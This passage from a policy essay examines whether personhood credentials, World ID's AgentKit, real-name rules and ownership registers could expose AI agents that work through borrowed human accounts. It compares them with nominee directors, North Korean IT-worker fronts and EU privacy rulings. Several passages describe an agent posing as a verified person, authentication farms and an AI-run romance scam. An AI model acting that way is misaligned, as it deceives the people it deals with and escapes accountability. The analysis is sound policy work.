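3. When Petrie opens an account, her phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site that the phone holds one of the secrets on the list, without showing which one.
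4. The phone also sends a pseudonym, which it computes from the secret and the site's name:

pseudonym = H(secret, site's name)

H is a scrambling function like the one used for agent IDs, but here the secret stays on Petrie's phone instead of with a registry. The issuer cannot see where she uses her credential, and two sites cannot match her pseudonyms even if they work with the issuer. But she has the same pseudonym every time she visits the marketplace, so the marketplace would notice if she tried to open a second account or came back after a suspension.

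Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person only one credential, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. With several issuers, someone could hold four or five credentials but not thousands. Issuers wouldn't have to scan anyone's body. A government could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, for example, and British Columbia already issues something similar.

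An AI agent could also use a credential to show that it acts for a real person. If the agent misbehaved, the site could suspend that person's credential. Adler and colleagues concede that this gives a victim nobody to sue, because the person stays anonymous. Lena Voss, the illustrator owed $1,800, could get her customer banned but would not get her money.

### World ID

The largest such scheme is World ID, from World, an identity network that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. Its main credential, Proof of Human, requires an in-person iris scan by a device called an Orb. In October 2026 World made its ID app available in more than 150 countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). People who have not been scanned can use weaker proofs based on a quick phone check or a government document.

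Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that about 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April, up from 6 million in July 2024. Only about 1.1 million of them were in North America, well under 1% of the population. A marketplace that required a World ID from its American freelancers would for now turn nearly all of them away.

In March 2026 World also launched AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to AI agents, according to Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*. A site can then apply a single limit to all of one person's agents, such as one free trial per person, in MEXC's example. The software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on ways to confirm that a human approved a particular action by an AI. Tinder is bringing a test of verified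 dating profiles from Japan to the United States. In October World launched tools for banks that combine proof that a user is human with checks on agents, according to Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

Petrie would pass all of this. She could look into an Orb and hand her verified account to the broker the next day. With AgentKit, she could even delegate her World ID to Larkmoor's agent. The agent would then appear on the marketplace as backed by a verified human, though Petrie has never given it an instruction.

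Adler and colleagues foresaw this problem, imagining someone who gives a verified dating profile to an AI to run a romance scam. They also warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to AI, much as bots already send CAPTCHAs to humans who solve them for a fraction of a cent. They reply that a scammer with one profile does far less damage than one with hundreds. That is true as long as scammers have difficulty getting other people's names, but the much older trade in company directors suggests that names are not hard to get.

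### Directors who signed for cash

In November 2012 three news organisations published a joint investigation of 28 nominee directors who served as the public faces of more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each (Center for Public Integrity, *Secrecy for Sale*, 2012). The same people held posts at more than 8,900 British companies, according to a Guardian report reposted on the blog Giffenman Miscellania.

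One of the 28 was Sarah Petre-Mears, who at 38 appeared in official records as the director of more than 1,200 companies. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which took part in the investigation, a courier brought her batches of company papers, and she signed them for cash. She passed resolutions, allotted shares and helped set up bank accounts, apparently without needing to know much about the clients. Her name appeared on Russian purchases of luxury property and on casino and porn sites.

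She and her business partner, who had at least 1,100 directorships of his own, had once lived on Sark, a Channel Island where this trade was so well known that people called it the "Sark Lark". By 2012 they had a home on Nevis, in the Caribbean. John Parker, who registered companies with her as nominee, said that the British government was trying to stop the Sark Lark and that the couple had decided to act first. International Adviser's *Investigation finds sham offshore directorship* (2012) found that, a decade after a British crackdown, the trade was thriving in the Caribbean, Dubai, Cyprus and Mauritius. A spokeswoman for the premier of Nevis said Britain's lost taxes were "not really a problem for us".

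The reporters exposed Petre-Mears with public records and a lot of travel. The British company register listed 12 addresses for her. Several were post office boxes, and the only one that looked like a home was a cottage she had left more than ten years earlier. But the number of her directorships alone was probably suspicious enough. KUNC's *The 38-year-old woman who controls more than 1,200 companies* (2012) mentions an even simpler test, asking to meet the directors. When its reporters tried this with an offshore company they owned, the directors quit.

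### A planeload of weapons

In December 2009 Thai authorities seized 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons from a cargo plane in Bangkok. According to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), the weapons were bound for Iran, and a New Zealand company, SP Trading, had leased the plane. The company's director, Lu Zhang, was also listed as a director of 78 other companies. OCCRP's *Kiss the Global Registry* describes her as a former fast-food employee.

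SP Trading's official shareholder, a company called Vicam, was a front too. Vicam was the registered owner of nearly 2,500 companies, according to *Company linked to illegal arms trade moves house* (Baldwin, 2010). GT Group, a firm in Vanuatu that set up companies for foreign clients, was behind the arrangement. In *SP Trading Limited* (2009), a statement issued a week after the seizure, GT Group wrote that it followed each country's rules on identifying clients and was not responsible for what the companies did. The NZ Herald reported that the man who had set up SP Trading said he knew nothing about Zhang because he had only done the incorporation.

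Zhang, whose name was on a public register the whole time, was easy to find. By June 2010 she faced 76 charges of making false statements to New Zealand's Companies Office, according to Baldwin (2010), in *Arms trading company director faces 76 charges*. That October, Oxfam's *Brokers Without Borders* (2010) noted that nobody had yet held the people who arranged the shipment to account. Four years after the seizure, the UN and several governments finished an investigation that uncovered dozens of shell companies involving at least 16 countries, NK News reported.

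### Americans who lent their names to North Korean workers

North Korea also uses other people's names to get its programmers jobs at Western companies. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cites an estimate that the schemes bring the government $800 million a year. Many of the names are stolen, like those Didenko sold. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes another case with at least 80 stolen identities. In other cases, Americans have lent their own names.

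Three of them were sentenced in Georgia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, they let overseas workers write CVs in their names and helped the workers pass the employers' vetting, which included video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. They installed remote-access software on the laptops employers sent to their homes. They also acted as money mules by letting the workers open bank accounts in the defendants' names to receive the salaries.

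| | Received, at least | Ordered to forfeit | Forfeiture as a multiple of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Travis, a serving soldier | $51,397 | $193,265 | about 4 |
| Jason Salazar | $4,500 | $409,876 | about 91 |
| Audricus Phagnasay | $3,450 | $681,926 | about 198 |

Employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, and the three men together kept less than 5% of it. Petrie's $150 out of $3,000 is a similar share. Travis was sentenced to 12 months in prison.

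Minh Vong, a nail salon employee according to Fortune, lent his name on a larger scale. He showed his real driving licence and passport to the head of a Virginia company in a video interview. A man in China then did the work, which included software for the Federal Aviation Administration. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* reports that at least 13 employers paid more than $970,000 in total. Vong got 15 months in prison.

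The comparison with AI is limited because a North Korean programmer is human and could get a personhood credential himself. He only needs to borrow an American name and address, while an AI agent also needs a person to get the credential for it. But the cases show how much people will do for the money, and a market for accounts already exists. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022, a range too wide to establish much beyond the trade's existence.

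### One credential each

A strict limit on directorships would have hurt the nominee business of 2012. If nobody could hold more than five, 21,500 companies would have needed 4,300 directors instead of 28. Recruiting more people would have cost more, and any of them might have revealed the arrangement.

The limit helps less on a marketplace that already allows only one account per passport, because Larkmoor already pays for each name. If scarcity pushed Petrie's price from $150 to $600 a month, Larkmoor would still keep $2,400 of the $3,000 her account earns. The limit works much better against accounts that earn little, since nobody will pay $150 a month for a profile that posts fake reviews worth $2. Personhood credentials therefore look more promising against spam and rigged votes than against an agent with a well-paid job.

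Having several issuers also loosens the limit. If the marketplace accepted credentials from four of them, Petrie could rent out four accounts there.

### Punishing the lender

Petrie earns $1,800 a year from her login. If she had a one in fifty chance of getting caught each year, a penalty above $90,000 would outweigh her earnings on average. The court in Georgia ordered Phagnasay to forfeit more than seven times that. Penalties of this size should deter anyone who works out the odds, but recruiters look for people who won't. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI has seen North Koreans discuss where to find Americans "facing financial stress", and that the North Koreans often pose as Chinese workers or as people displaced by the war in Ukraine.

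Prosecutions may have limited this trade, but they have not ended it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports eight sentences in five months for people who hosted such laptops. In September 2026, agents still searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

Liability also stops at borders, as the move from Sark to Nevis showed. A credential that reveals only that its holder is human makes this worse, because one borrowed from someone in a country that never prosecutes lenders works as well as one borrowed from someone in Ohio. Punishment also tends to reach the front first. Zhang faced charges while the arms dealers did not, and the man in China appears in the public account of Vong's case as "John Doe", with the alias "William James". Petrie could identify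 only her broker to the police.

Suspending her credential would hardly hurt her, since she doesn't use the marketplace herself. Shutting her out of other sites as well would require linking her pseudonyms, which the design prevents.

### Checking again

Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or to require regular checks, so that a stolen or sold one does not work forever. Repeated checks work against theft because the thief needs the victim's face or iris every time. They don't stop someone from willingly lending a credential, because the lender can appear for each check. The FBI reports that North Koreans pay Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings, give urine samples and submit fingerprints.

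A daily ten-minute check would take Petrie five hours a month, so $150 would still pay her $30 an hour. Repeating the checks does limit how many accounts one person can front. Petre-Mears signed papers in batches, but a daily ten-minute check for each of 1,200 companies would have taken her 200 hours a day.

A better check would test whether the account holder knows what the account has been doing. The marketplace could call Petrie without warning and ask about last week's articles. Many fronts would probably fail, judging by the offshore directors who quit rather than meet their own client. But an agent could easily send Petrie a page of notes, or feed her the answers during the call. Pindrop (2026), a company that sells identity checks, reports that in July 2026 agencies from 11 countries recommended in-person interviews as a stronger check, but warned that hired proxies might attend them.

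### Looking for one controller behind many names

This method has the best record in finance. *At least half of the 21,500 companies revealed by the Guardian/ICIJ* (2012), a post on the blog Naked Capitalism, used New Zealand's publicly searchable company register to connect just under 11,000 of those companies to 16 nominee directors who had worked closely with GT Group. It identified the firm that supplied the fronts, but not the clients who hired them.

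Personhood credentials would remove the main clue to a hired front. Petre-Mears stood out because the same name appeared 1,200 times, but someone who lends out a credential would appear only once on each site, under pseudonyms that nobody could match across sites. AgentKit doesn't fill this gap, because it counts how many agents are linked to one human, and Larkmoor has a single agent operating through many people.

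The marketplace would have to look for other things the accounts share, such as a device, a bank account that receives the earnings, or a habit of working at all hours, which Adler and colleagues suggest as a sign of AI. Larkmoor can easily vary most of these. Hiding the names from its provider would be harder, because the agent signs as Petrie in one session and as somebody else in the next. A provider could count how many different people each customer's agents claim to be. But a company that answers email for hundreds of small businesses would produce the same pattern, so the provider would still have to ask who had authorised the agent to use each name.

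## The case against identity duties, and the dispute over who may look

Comparing names across many accounts works only if somebody has collected the names. Opponents of identity duties would prefer that nobody collected them, or that very few people could see them. They developed their arguments about people who posted comments or owned shares, long before AI agents could run accounts. Those arguments are still relevant because a rule meant to expose Larkmoor would also apply to every real freelancer on the same marketplace.

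### What people lose with their anonymity

An honest freelancer may have good reasons to hide her identity. She may criticise her government under a pen name, or have a violent former husband who is still looking for her. She may have an agent rewrite her articles so that nobody recognises her style, and a duty to name the agent's principal would then expose her. In *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (August 2012), the Constitutional Court of Korea argued that anonymity lets people without power criticise the state and the majority despite pressure to keep quiet. The Korean civil-society group PSPD, in *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration*, adds that people who must identify themselves before posting censor themselves, even when their posts are lawful.

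Identity duties also require someone to store the names in a database, which can leak. Open Rights Group's *Online anonymity* argues that efforts to remove anonymity can create serious security threats for users. Pseudonymous agent IDs would keep names from shops, but the registry would still hold every name.

Most of the burden also falls on honest users. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are rented out, and asks every account holder to take a ten-minute check each month. The honest freelancers would spend 16,500 hours a month on it. People like Petrie would take the check too, but someone would pay them for their time. Complaints about the burden on honest businesses helped persuade the United States to exempt its own companies in 2025 from having to report who owns them.

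Opponents point out that fraud and harassment are already illegal, and that police can look for a suspect after a complaint without first identifying everyone else. Their argument depends on police being able to find the suspect later, which is harder with an agent than with someone who posts insults from home. Tracing an agent through its provider's logs fits their argument better than registration does, because the search begins only after something has gone wrong. But it requires the provider to keep its customers' prompts for weeks, and these can reveal more about a person than a passport scan.

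### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried a broad identity duty from 2007 to 2012. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* describes a 2004 amendment that had already required real names on election-related websites. After several incidents in which anonymous attacks badly hurt people, parliament extended the idea to large websites in general.

The rule applied at first to portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 users a day, and to news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. A site could still let people post under nicknames, but it had to verify who they were first. Most sites did this through credit-rating agencies, which checked a person's name against details such as a phone number or national identity number (the resident registration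 number). The site then had to keep the information for as long as the post stayed up and for six months after it came down.

South Korea's government wanted to reduce abuse, and it may have done so slightly. According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), a study by the regulator found that malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and fell by only 0.9 percentage points the following year.

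Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a larger effect on one forum. They looked for 34 swear words on the politics board of a big portal where people used nicknames. The share of posts containing at least one of these words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after. In the same period a year earlier, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share hardly changed.

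The effect looks real, but its cause is hard to determine. Most large sites had already been checking identities at sign-up, so existing members didn't have to do anything new. They may have heard about the law and become more careful. Cho and Kim also followed individual users and found that the most frequent posters were more likely to keep swearing after the law than a similar group had been the year before. Part of the overall drop may therefore reflect a change in who was posting.

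Evidence from the end of the period is less favourable. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, studied comments on 26 news sites during the April 2012 election campaign, when some sites had stopped checking identities because the law was about to end. The sites that still checked had no less abuse, and possibly more. Abuse was lower among people who chose to comment through their own social media accounts. However, the sites chose whether to keep checking, and those with the rowdiest readers may have been the most reluctant to stop.

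China's later real-name rules have also produced mixed results. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* found that posts on an investment platform became more informative after the platform began verifying users' names. But *The Impact of Anonymity*, Li and Hui's study of more than 1.9 million forum posts, found that piracy fell briefly but increased in the long run.

The Korean rule was easy to avoid. In 2009 YouTube refused to verify its users and instead switched off uploads and comments for people in South Korea, who could get them back by changing their country setting.

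The leak that opponents had feared came in July 2011, when hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of Nate, a web portal, and Cyworld, a social network run by the same company. South Korea had about 50 million people. The stolen data included resident registration numbers. The rule was only partly to blame, because Korean sites had collected these numbers before 2007. But it gave them a legal reason to keep collecting identity data. The theft also undermined the identity check, since anyone with a stolen name and the matching number could try to pass as somebody else. That December the regulator announced that it would repeal the rule.

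The Constitutional Court struck it down first, unanimously, on 23 August 2012. The judges accepted that the government's aim was legitimate and that identity checks could help achieve it, but they found that the state had less intrusive ways to deal with abuse. Police could trace offenders through internet addresses and other evidence, sites could remove or block posts, and victims could sue. The judges also thought that the rule covered too many sites and kept data for too long. It stopped foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number from posting, and it pushed other users towards foreign sites. The regulator's own research gave no evidence that defamatory posts had fallen significantly.

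One passage in the decision describes Petrie's account almost exactly. The government had argued that verification would help identify wrongdoers. The judges replied that it would fail whenever a wrongdoer used another person's name and number, and that identifying the wrongdoer would then require ordinary investigation anyway.

The court struck down the election-time real-name rule in January 2021, according to Election Judgments' *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). In 2022 it upheld, by five votes to four, a real-name rule for message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. A freelance marketplace handles payments and contracts, so a duty to identify its users would restrict political speech much less than the 2007 rule did. But a duty covering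 every site where an agent might post would closely resemble the 2007 rule.

### Three European rulings on ownership data

In Europe the main legal fight has been over access to names that governments already hold. A 2018 directive required EU countries to open their registers of beneficial owners to everyone. A property developer in Luxembourg objected, and in November 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, declared the provision invalid. The court explained in its *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20* (2022) that open access went beyond what was "strictly necessary" and was disproportionate to the aim of fighting money laundering.

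The legal test comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data in Articles 7 and 8. Any government interference with these rights must have a basis in law, leave their essence intact and serve a recognised public aim. It must also be suited to that aim, go no further than strictly necessary, and do harm proportionate to its benefit. Most of the argument is about necessity, because a court that can think of a less intrusive measure will usually require the government to use it.

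On 21 May 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the test to Italian trust mandates. Under such a mandate, a trust company manages a client's assets in its own name, while the client still owns them. Italy required the companies to report the beneficial owners, and allowed outsiders with a "legitimate interest" to apply to see the data. The *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-684/24* (2026) found this kind of access compatible with the Charter.

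Kanstinger (2026), in *ECJ*, explains the difference from 2022. The Italian system is open only to people who can show an interest in combating money laundering, terrorist financing or related crimes. Officials can also withhold an entry in exceptional cases, for example if disclosure would expose the owner to kidnapping, blackmail or harassment. The court's only objection was that the Italian judge had no power to keep the data hidden while an owner appealed against being refused an exemption, so others could copy it before the owner won.

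The ruling of 3 September 2026 concerned shareholders in Latvia, including those with only a few shares. Latvian law put their names, identity numbers, contact addresses and shareholdings online, where users could download them in bulk without identifying themselves. Seventeen minority shareholders complained. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) describes this publication as a serious interference, because the data can help someone profile a person's wealth and investments.

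Latvia's constitutional court had identified three aims for the law: protecting people who deal with a company, preventing money laundering and terrorist financing, and enforcing sanctions. The EU judges thought that publishing the names of minority shareholders did nothing useful for the first. For the other two, they said, Latvia could limit access to people with a legitimate interest, and for sanctions it could disclose only the shareholders on sanctions lists. Cobalt, the law firm that represented the shareholders, welcomed the judgment for drawing "a clear line" around public access to personal data.

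None of these rulings stops a government from collecting names. They would also probably restrict publishing the name of a company such as Larkmoor less than publishing an individual's name, because the privacy rights at issue belonged to human beings.

### What journalists lost

Transparency campaigners reply that limited access works badly in practice. Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers* credits the open registers with helping journalists and activists uncover a former Czech prime minister's conflicts of interest and the hidden assets of sanctioned Russians. A year after the 2022 ruling, journalists and civil society groups in 13 of the 27 EU countries either had no access or had to meet often complex requirements to get it. Malta shut journalists out altogether. They regained regular access only in April 2026, with help from a foundation named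 after the murdered reporter Daphne Caruana Galizia, according to the foundation's *Transparency win* (2026).

In 2025 Transparency International tested the systems in 14 countries by applying for data itself. *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes what happened:

- Sweden granted access immediately, and Belgium answered in less than a week.
- France and Austria took about 20 days.
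- Ireland refused because the application did not link the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country.
- Hungary took four months to respond and refused, asking for proof of close ties to the company.
- Germany had still not answered an application from March when the group published its results.
- Spain's login page didn't work, though a separate request by the group's Spanish branch succeeded after about six months.

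These were the old national systems. Under a newer EU directive, journalists and researchers who work on money laundering no longer have to prove their interest for each company, and registries have 12 working days to answer an application. Countries had until July 2026 to put this into law. Campaigners have reason to be sceptical, because the EU already tried legitimate-interest access under a 2015 directive, and Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* calls the results "ineffective in practice".

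Whoever decides which interests are legitimate can protect powerful people as well as vulnerable ones. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network gives an example from Argentina, where the commercial registry restricted access to shareholder data when a former vice president came under investigation for corruption. Officials decided that the journalists and legislators looking into the case had no legitimate interest, which forced them to go to court.

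Knobel also objects that several countries have published shareholder data for decades without evidence of misuse. He quotes the court's answer that it doesn't matter whether anyone has been inconvenienced. This is probably the deepest disagreement between the two sides. The judges see exposing someone's finances to strangers as an interference that needs a strong justification even if nothing bad follows, while the campaigners want to see actual harm before they give up a useful tool. The court also held that a registry's difficulty in checking people's reasons does not make open access strictly necessary. An understaffed registry could therefore comply with the ruling while leaving requests unanswered.

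The campaigners have a good point about minority shareholders. Knobel imagines two people who each hold 49.5% of a company and can't agree, so the owner of the remaining 1% decides every vote. But he weakens his case elsewhere by noting that anyone who wants privacy can already hold shares through another company. The Financial Transparency Coalition's *Public Access to Shareholder Registries in Europe Is Under Threat* (2026) makes a similar point about Latvia, where investors can fairly easily trade through a foreign or holding company that appears as the shareholder. If so, a public list is more likely to expose a small investor who buys in her own name than the person a reporter is looking for.

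### Who could look up Petrie's account

Suppose the marketplace had to keep a record of each account's holder, its operator and anyone else it acts for. The law could give access to everyone, to people with a legitimate interest, or only to the authorities. It could also keep the record sealed until a court or similar body ordered its release. The choice would affect these people differently:

| Access | A client who found hidden advertising | A reporter investigating the vitamin company | A man looking for his former wife, another freelancer |
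|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Looks it up | Can search every account | Looks her up |
| Legitimate interest | Depends on how the law defines it | Probably, after applying | No, unless he lies convincingly |
| Authorities only | Has to interest an official in the case | No | No |
| Sealed until due process | Needs a court order | Very unlikely | No |

The client might not qualify under a legitimate-interest rule copied from Europe, where the interest must concern money laundering or related crimes. An undisclosed advert for vitamins would rarely meet that test. A law for AI-run accounts would need its own definition of legitimate interest, perhaps covering anyone who has paid the account or lost money because of it.

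The reporter can learn little from a single record. If Petrie's record contains only her own name, the reporter needs to compare it with hundreds of others and look for something they share. The bloggers who linked the nominee directors' companies could do so because anyone could search New Zealand's register. But in the Latvian case, the European judges objected most strongly to bulk access by strangers. As a compromise, the marketplace or a regulator could run the comparison and release only the suspicious clusters, but the public would then have to trust them to do it.

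Delay would do more damage here than in a company investigation, because a provider's logs may be gone after 30 days, while a shareholder list from last year is still useful. A client who waited 20 days for an answer, as applicants did in France and Austria, would have ten days left to get the provider to search its logs. After a four-month wait like Hungary's, they would probably be gone.

Sealing the records protects honest freelancers best, and it works for frauds serious enough to justify the cost of going to court. For small harms spread over many accounts, it is almost the same as having no record. It seems more sensible to publicly name the companies that operate agents and release individuals' names only for a good reason. But access rules don't make a record accurate, so this mixed system would still fail for Petrie's account if Larkmoor left its own name out.

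### Amanda Smith's Cash App account

A false record can also seriously harm the person it names. *Someone Opened a CashApp In Her Name. She Faces Years in Prison* (Cox, 2026) describes the case of Amanda Smith, a 47-year-old from Pennsylvania. In February 2026, a man in Arkansas reported that he had paid $1,000 for goods he saw on Facebook Marketplace. A scammer had taken over the seller's Facebook account and told the buyer to send the money to "his wife's" account on Cash App, a payment service. That account was in Smith's name.

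A detective obtained a search warrant for the account data, which included Smith's Social Security number and date of birth. He checked these against her driving licence and a commercial database that police use. In April officers arrested her at home, and she spent three nights in jail. She says she had never been to Arkansas or used Cash App. She faces up to six years in prison, and the case was still open in October.

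Much of the other information on the account did not fit her. Neither she nor her husband had ever lived at the address. TechSpot's *Woman spends three nights in jail and faces six years in prison* (2026) adds that someone had used the account over Verizon connections, whereas Smith says she has always been with another phone company. Within hours of the payment, the money had moved to a network of other accounts. *Woman faces years in prison over a Cash App account* (Arntz, 2026) reports that someone had used the same phone number to open an account on another payment service under a completely different name.

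The detective's checks established that Amanda Smith existed and that the Social Security number was hers, but they could not show that she ran the account. FATF makes this distinction between verifying someone's identity and verifying their status. Cash App asks for Social Security numbers partly to prevent fraud, and in this case the number led the police to her.

Cash App also refused to tell Smith anything about the account because she couldn't prove that she owned it, and she got the records only through the criminal case. Arguments about access usually concern outsiders such as journalists, but the person named in a record may need access more urgently. That person should at least be able to see the login and payment details, and to dispute them before anyone publishes their name or suspends their other accounts.

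The marketplace would hold the same passport scan if a thief had opened Petrie's account without her knowledge. Tracing could help clear her by leading to Larkmoor, but given the method's false-match rates, it could also add another innocent suspect. The tracing would have to happen quickly, because the police reached Smith about two months after the fraud, and by then a provider would probably have deleted the logs.

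## What ownership registers achieved and where they failed

A register of AI agents would rely on information from the people who run them, and someone like Larkmoor would have a strong reason to lie. Registers of company owners also rely on self-reporting. Britain opened the first fully public one in June 2016, so there are now ten years of evidence on what people report when they want to stay hidden.

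### Britain's unchecked register

British companies had to tell Companies House who their controllers were ("persons with significant control", in the law's words), and Companies House published the answers without checking them. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness and a team of volunteer data scientists analysed the whole register and compared it with other records, such as lists of company officers and politicians. By then 87% of the companies covered, almost 3.6 million, had named at least one controller. The analysis also turned up a lot of doubtful entries:

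| What the company reported | Companies | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No controller at all | 335,010 | Five equal shareholders hold only 20% each |
| A foreign company that probably doesn't qualify | 10,150 | The company misread the rules |
| A person who controls more than 100 companies | Over 9,000 | A formation agent is holding companies for sale |
| A circle of companies that control each other | 328 | A filing mistake, since British law bans circular shareholdings |

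Some entries were impossible. According to Comsure's *Analysing the UK Register* (2021), Global Witness counted about 4,000 controllers under the age of two, including one who had not been born yet.

Nobody knows how many of the 335,010 companies that declared no controller did so dishonestly. Some had made mistakes. The cabinet minister Jeremy Hunt and his wife each held more than 25% of a company whose first filing declared no controller, and his spokesman blamed the accountant. Other cases look more suspicious. At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 registered companies declared no controller, and 761 of them had the same director, a man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion.

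Three British companies also appeared in a case brought by PrivatBank, a large Ukrainian bank. The bank alleged that its former owners had siphoned off $1.7 billion, most of it through those companies' accounts. The former owners denied this. In 2017 all three companies stated that, as far as they could tell, they had no controller. Early the next year, two of them named the same man as their controller, with an address in the city where the bank has its headquarters. Readers of the register could not tell whether he really controlled them.

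Companies House put non-compliance at about 1.5%, but it mainly counted companies that had filed nothing. Global Witness thought the true share was far higher but admitted it couldn't give a number.

The register probably still did some good. More than 800 people were directors of over 100 companies each, but only 31 people were listed as controlling that many. Global Witness concluded that the rules had forced many companies with nominee directors to disclose more about who was in charge. That is plausible, though some of those companies may have declared that they had no controller.

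The group also credited the register with a sharp fall in new registrations of Scottish limited partnerships, a type of firm that money launderers had favoured. The rules covered these firms from June 2017, and by the end of that year registrations were 80% below their peak. But the peak was at the end of 2015, about 18 months before the rules applied, and bad publicity may have caused part of the fall.

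### The official review

The *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019), by BEIS, then the business ministry, recommended keeping the register. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *People with Significant Control* (2019), a minister said that the register was meeting its objectives and that its costs to business were proportionate and in line with the original estimates.

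Much of the evidence came from businesses. Tax Journal's *PSC register useful but not always accurate* describes a survey of 500 businesses and interviews with 30 organisations that had an interest in the register. According to the law firm Gateley, 92% of the businesses surveyed had registered their controllers. Such a survey is a reasonable way to measure the burden on honest companies, but it provides little information about dishonest ones, because a shell company with a hidden owner is unlikely to answer a questionnaire.

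The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the government's assessments of its own rules, sent the first version back as unfit for purpose. Among other faults, it had not assessed whether the register met its aims. RPC's *Post Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019) also notes that some users preferred other sources with more reliable data, while campaign groups said the register made their investigations quicker and cheaper. Both reactions make sense, because a false entry is useless to a bank that wants to know who owns one particular company but may be a good lead for an investigator comparing thousands of entries.

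### Who owns the offshore property

The property developer could have avoided this register by setting up his shell company in Jersey. In 2016 the British government promised a second register, for foreign companies that own land in Britain, but made little progress on it for almost six years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Parliament passed the necessary law in about two weeks.

This register had two improvements. A foreign company cannot get legal title to newly bought property until it registers, and a regulated British professional, such as a lawyer or accountant, must verify its information before it can register. In *Catch me if you can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) matched the register's entries, a year after it opened, with Land Registry data on 152,000 properties in England and Wales held by foreign companies. For 71% of those properties, essential information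 about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public.

The researchers found several causes, which overlap:

- At least 27% of the companies, with 69,000 properties, belonged to a trust structure, and the law kept trust details from the public.
- About a third named at least one other company as an owner, and in 17% of those cases there seemed to be no valid basis for doing so.
- One in ten named no beneficial owner.
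- The owners of between 6% and 9% of the properties appeared to have broken the law by not registering.

Most of this was legal. In a London School of Economics announcement, Poux called most of the problems "self-inflicted" and blamed flawed legislation more than rule-breaking. The 71% figure also depends on what the register is for. The government argued that it should show who owns the foreign company, even if someone else benefits from the property, and that only officials needed to see trust details. Even on that narrower view, essential information was missing for 31% of the properties.

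*Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026), by the British think tank Tax Policy Associates, found the human owner hidden in 44% of cases. This does not mean that the register has improved since 2023, because the think tank counted a property as disclosed once each company on its title had named a single individual other than a trustee, whereas Advani and colleagues wanted to identify everyone who benefits.

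Its figures by year of purchase are more useful, because they show what changed once buyers had to register to get their title:

| Year of purchase | Company not registered | "No beneficial owner" | Only a foreign company named | Only trustees named | Total hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 9% | 9% | 5% | 22% | 45% |
| 2023 | 2% | 12% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 2024 | 2% | 11% | 6% | 12% | 31% |
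| 2025 | 1% | 19% | 4% | 12% | 36% |

Almost everyone now registers, probably because the lawyers and lenders involved in a sale insist on it. But the share of buyers who say they have no beneficial owner has doubled. Tax Policy Associates suspects that weak enforcement has encouraged false statements. The reason could be more innocent, such as more purchases by funds with many small investors, and the jump to 19% is based on a single year. Still, a company that would prefer not to name anyone can easily say it has no beneficial owner, and Advani and colleagues point out that the professional who verifies the filing does not have to check it.

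Trustees are a harder problem. If the developer puts his flat in a trust, he can send the trustee a "letter of wishes", which the trustee is free to ignore but in practice follows. Professional trustees argue that the developer controls only a small part of their business, so they need not name him. Tax Policy Associates replies that the legal test is influence over the particular trust's activities, and it understands that the business ministry agrees. Even so, 181 of the 201 professional trustees on the register had never disclosed the person behind any of their properties.

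Similar companies report their beneficial owners differently. The investment firm Blackstone looked for anyone with significant influence over it and named its chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, as beneficial owner of more than 1,000 properties. Many other listed groups name only the parent company.

The penalties have been too weak to settle such arguments. Tax Policy Associates reports that the authorities issued 444 fines in the first two years and collected 14 of them, and it knows of no prosecutions.

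### Purchases from tax havens after 2022

A register with many gaps may still deter some people. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025), in *The End of Londongrad?*, looked for this effect in British property sales from 2018 to 2023. They compared purchases from 53 tax havens, where buyers had the most secrecy to lose, with purchases from 81 other foreign jurisdictions. They published their analysis plan before looking at any data from after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which makes it harder to select a favourable result.

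The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

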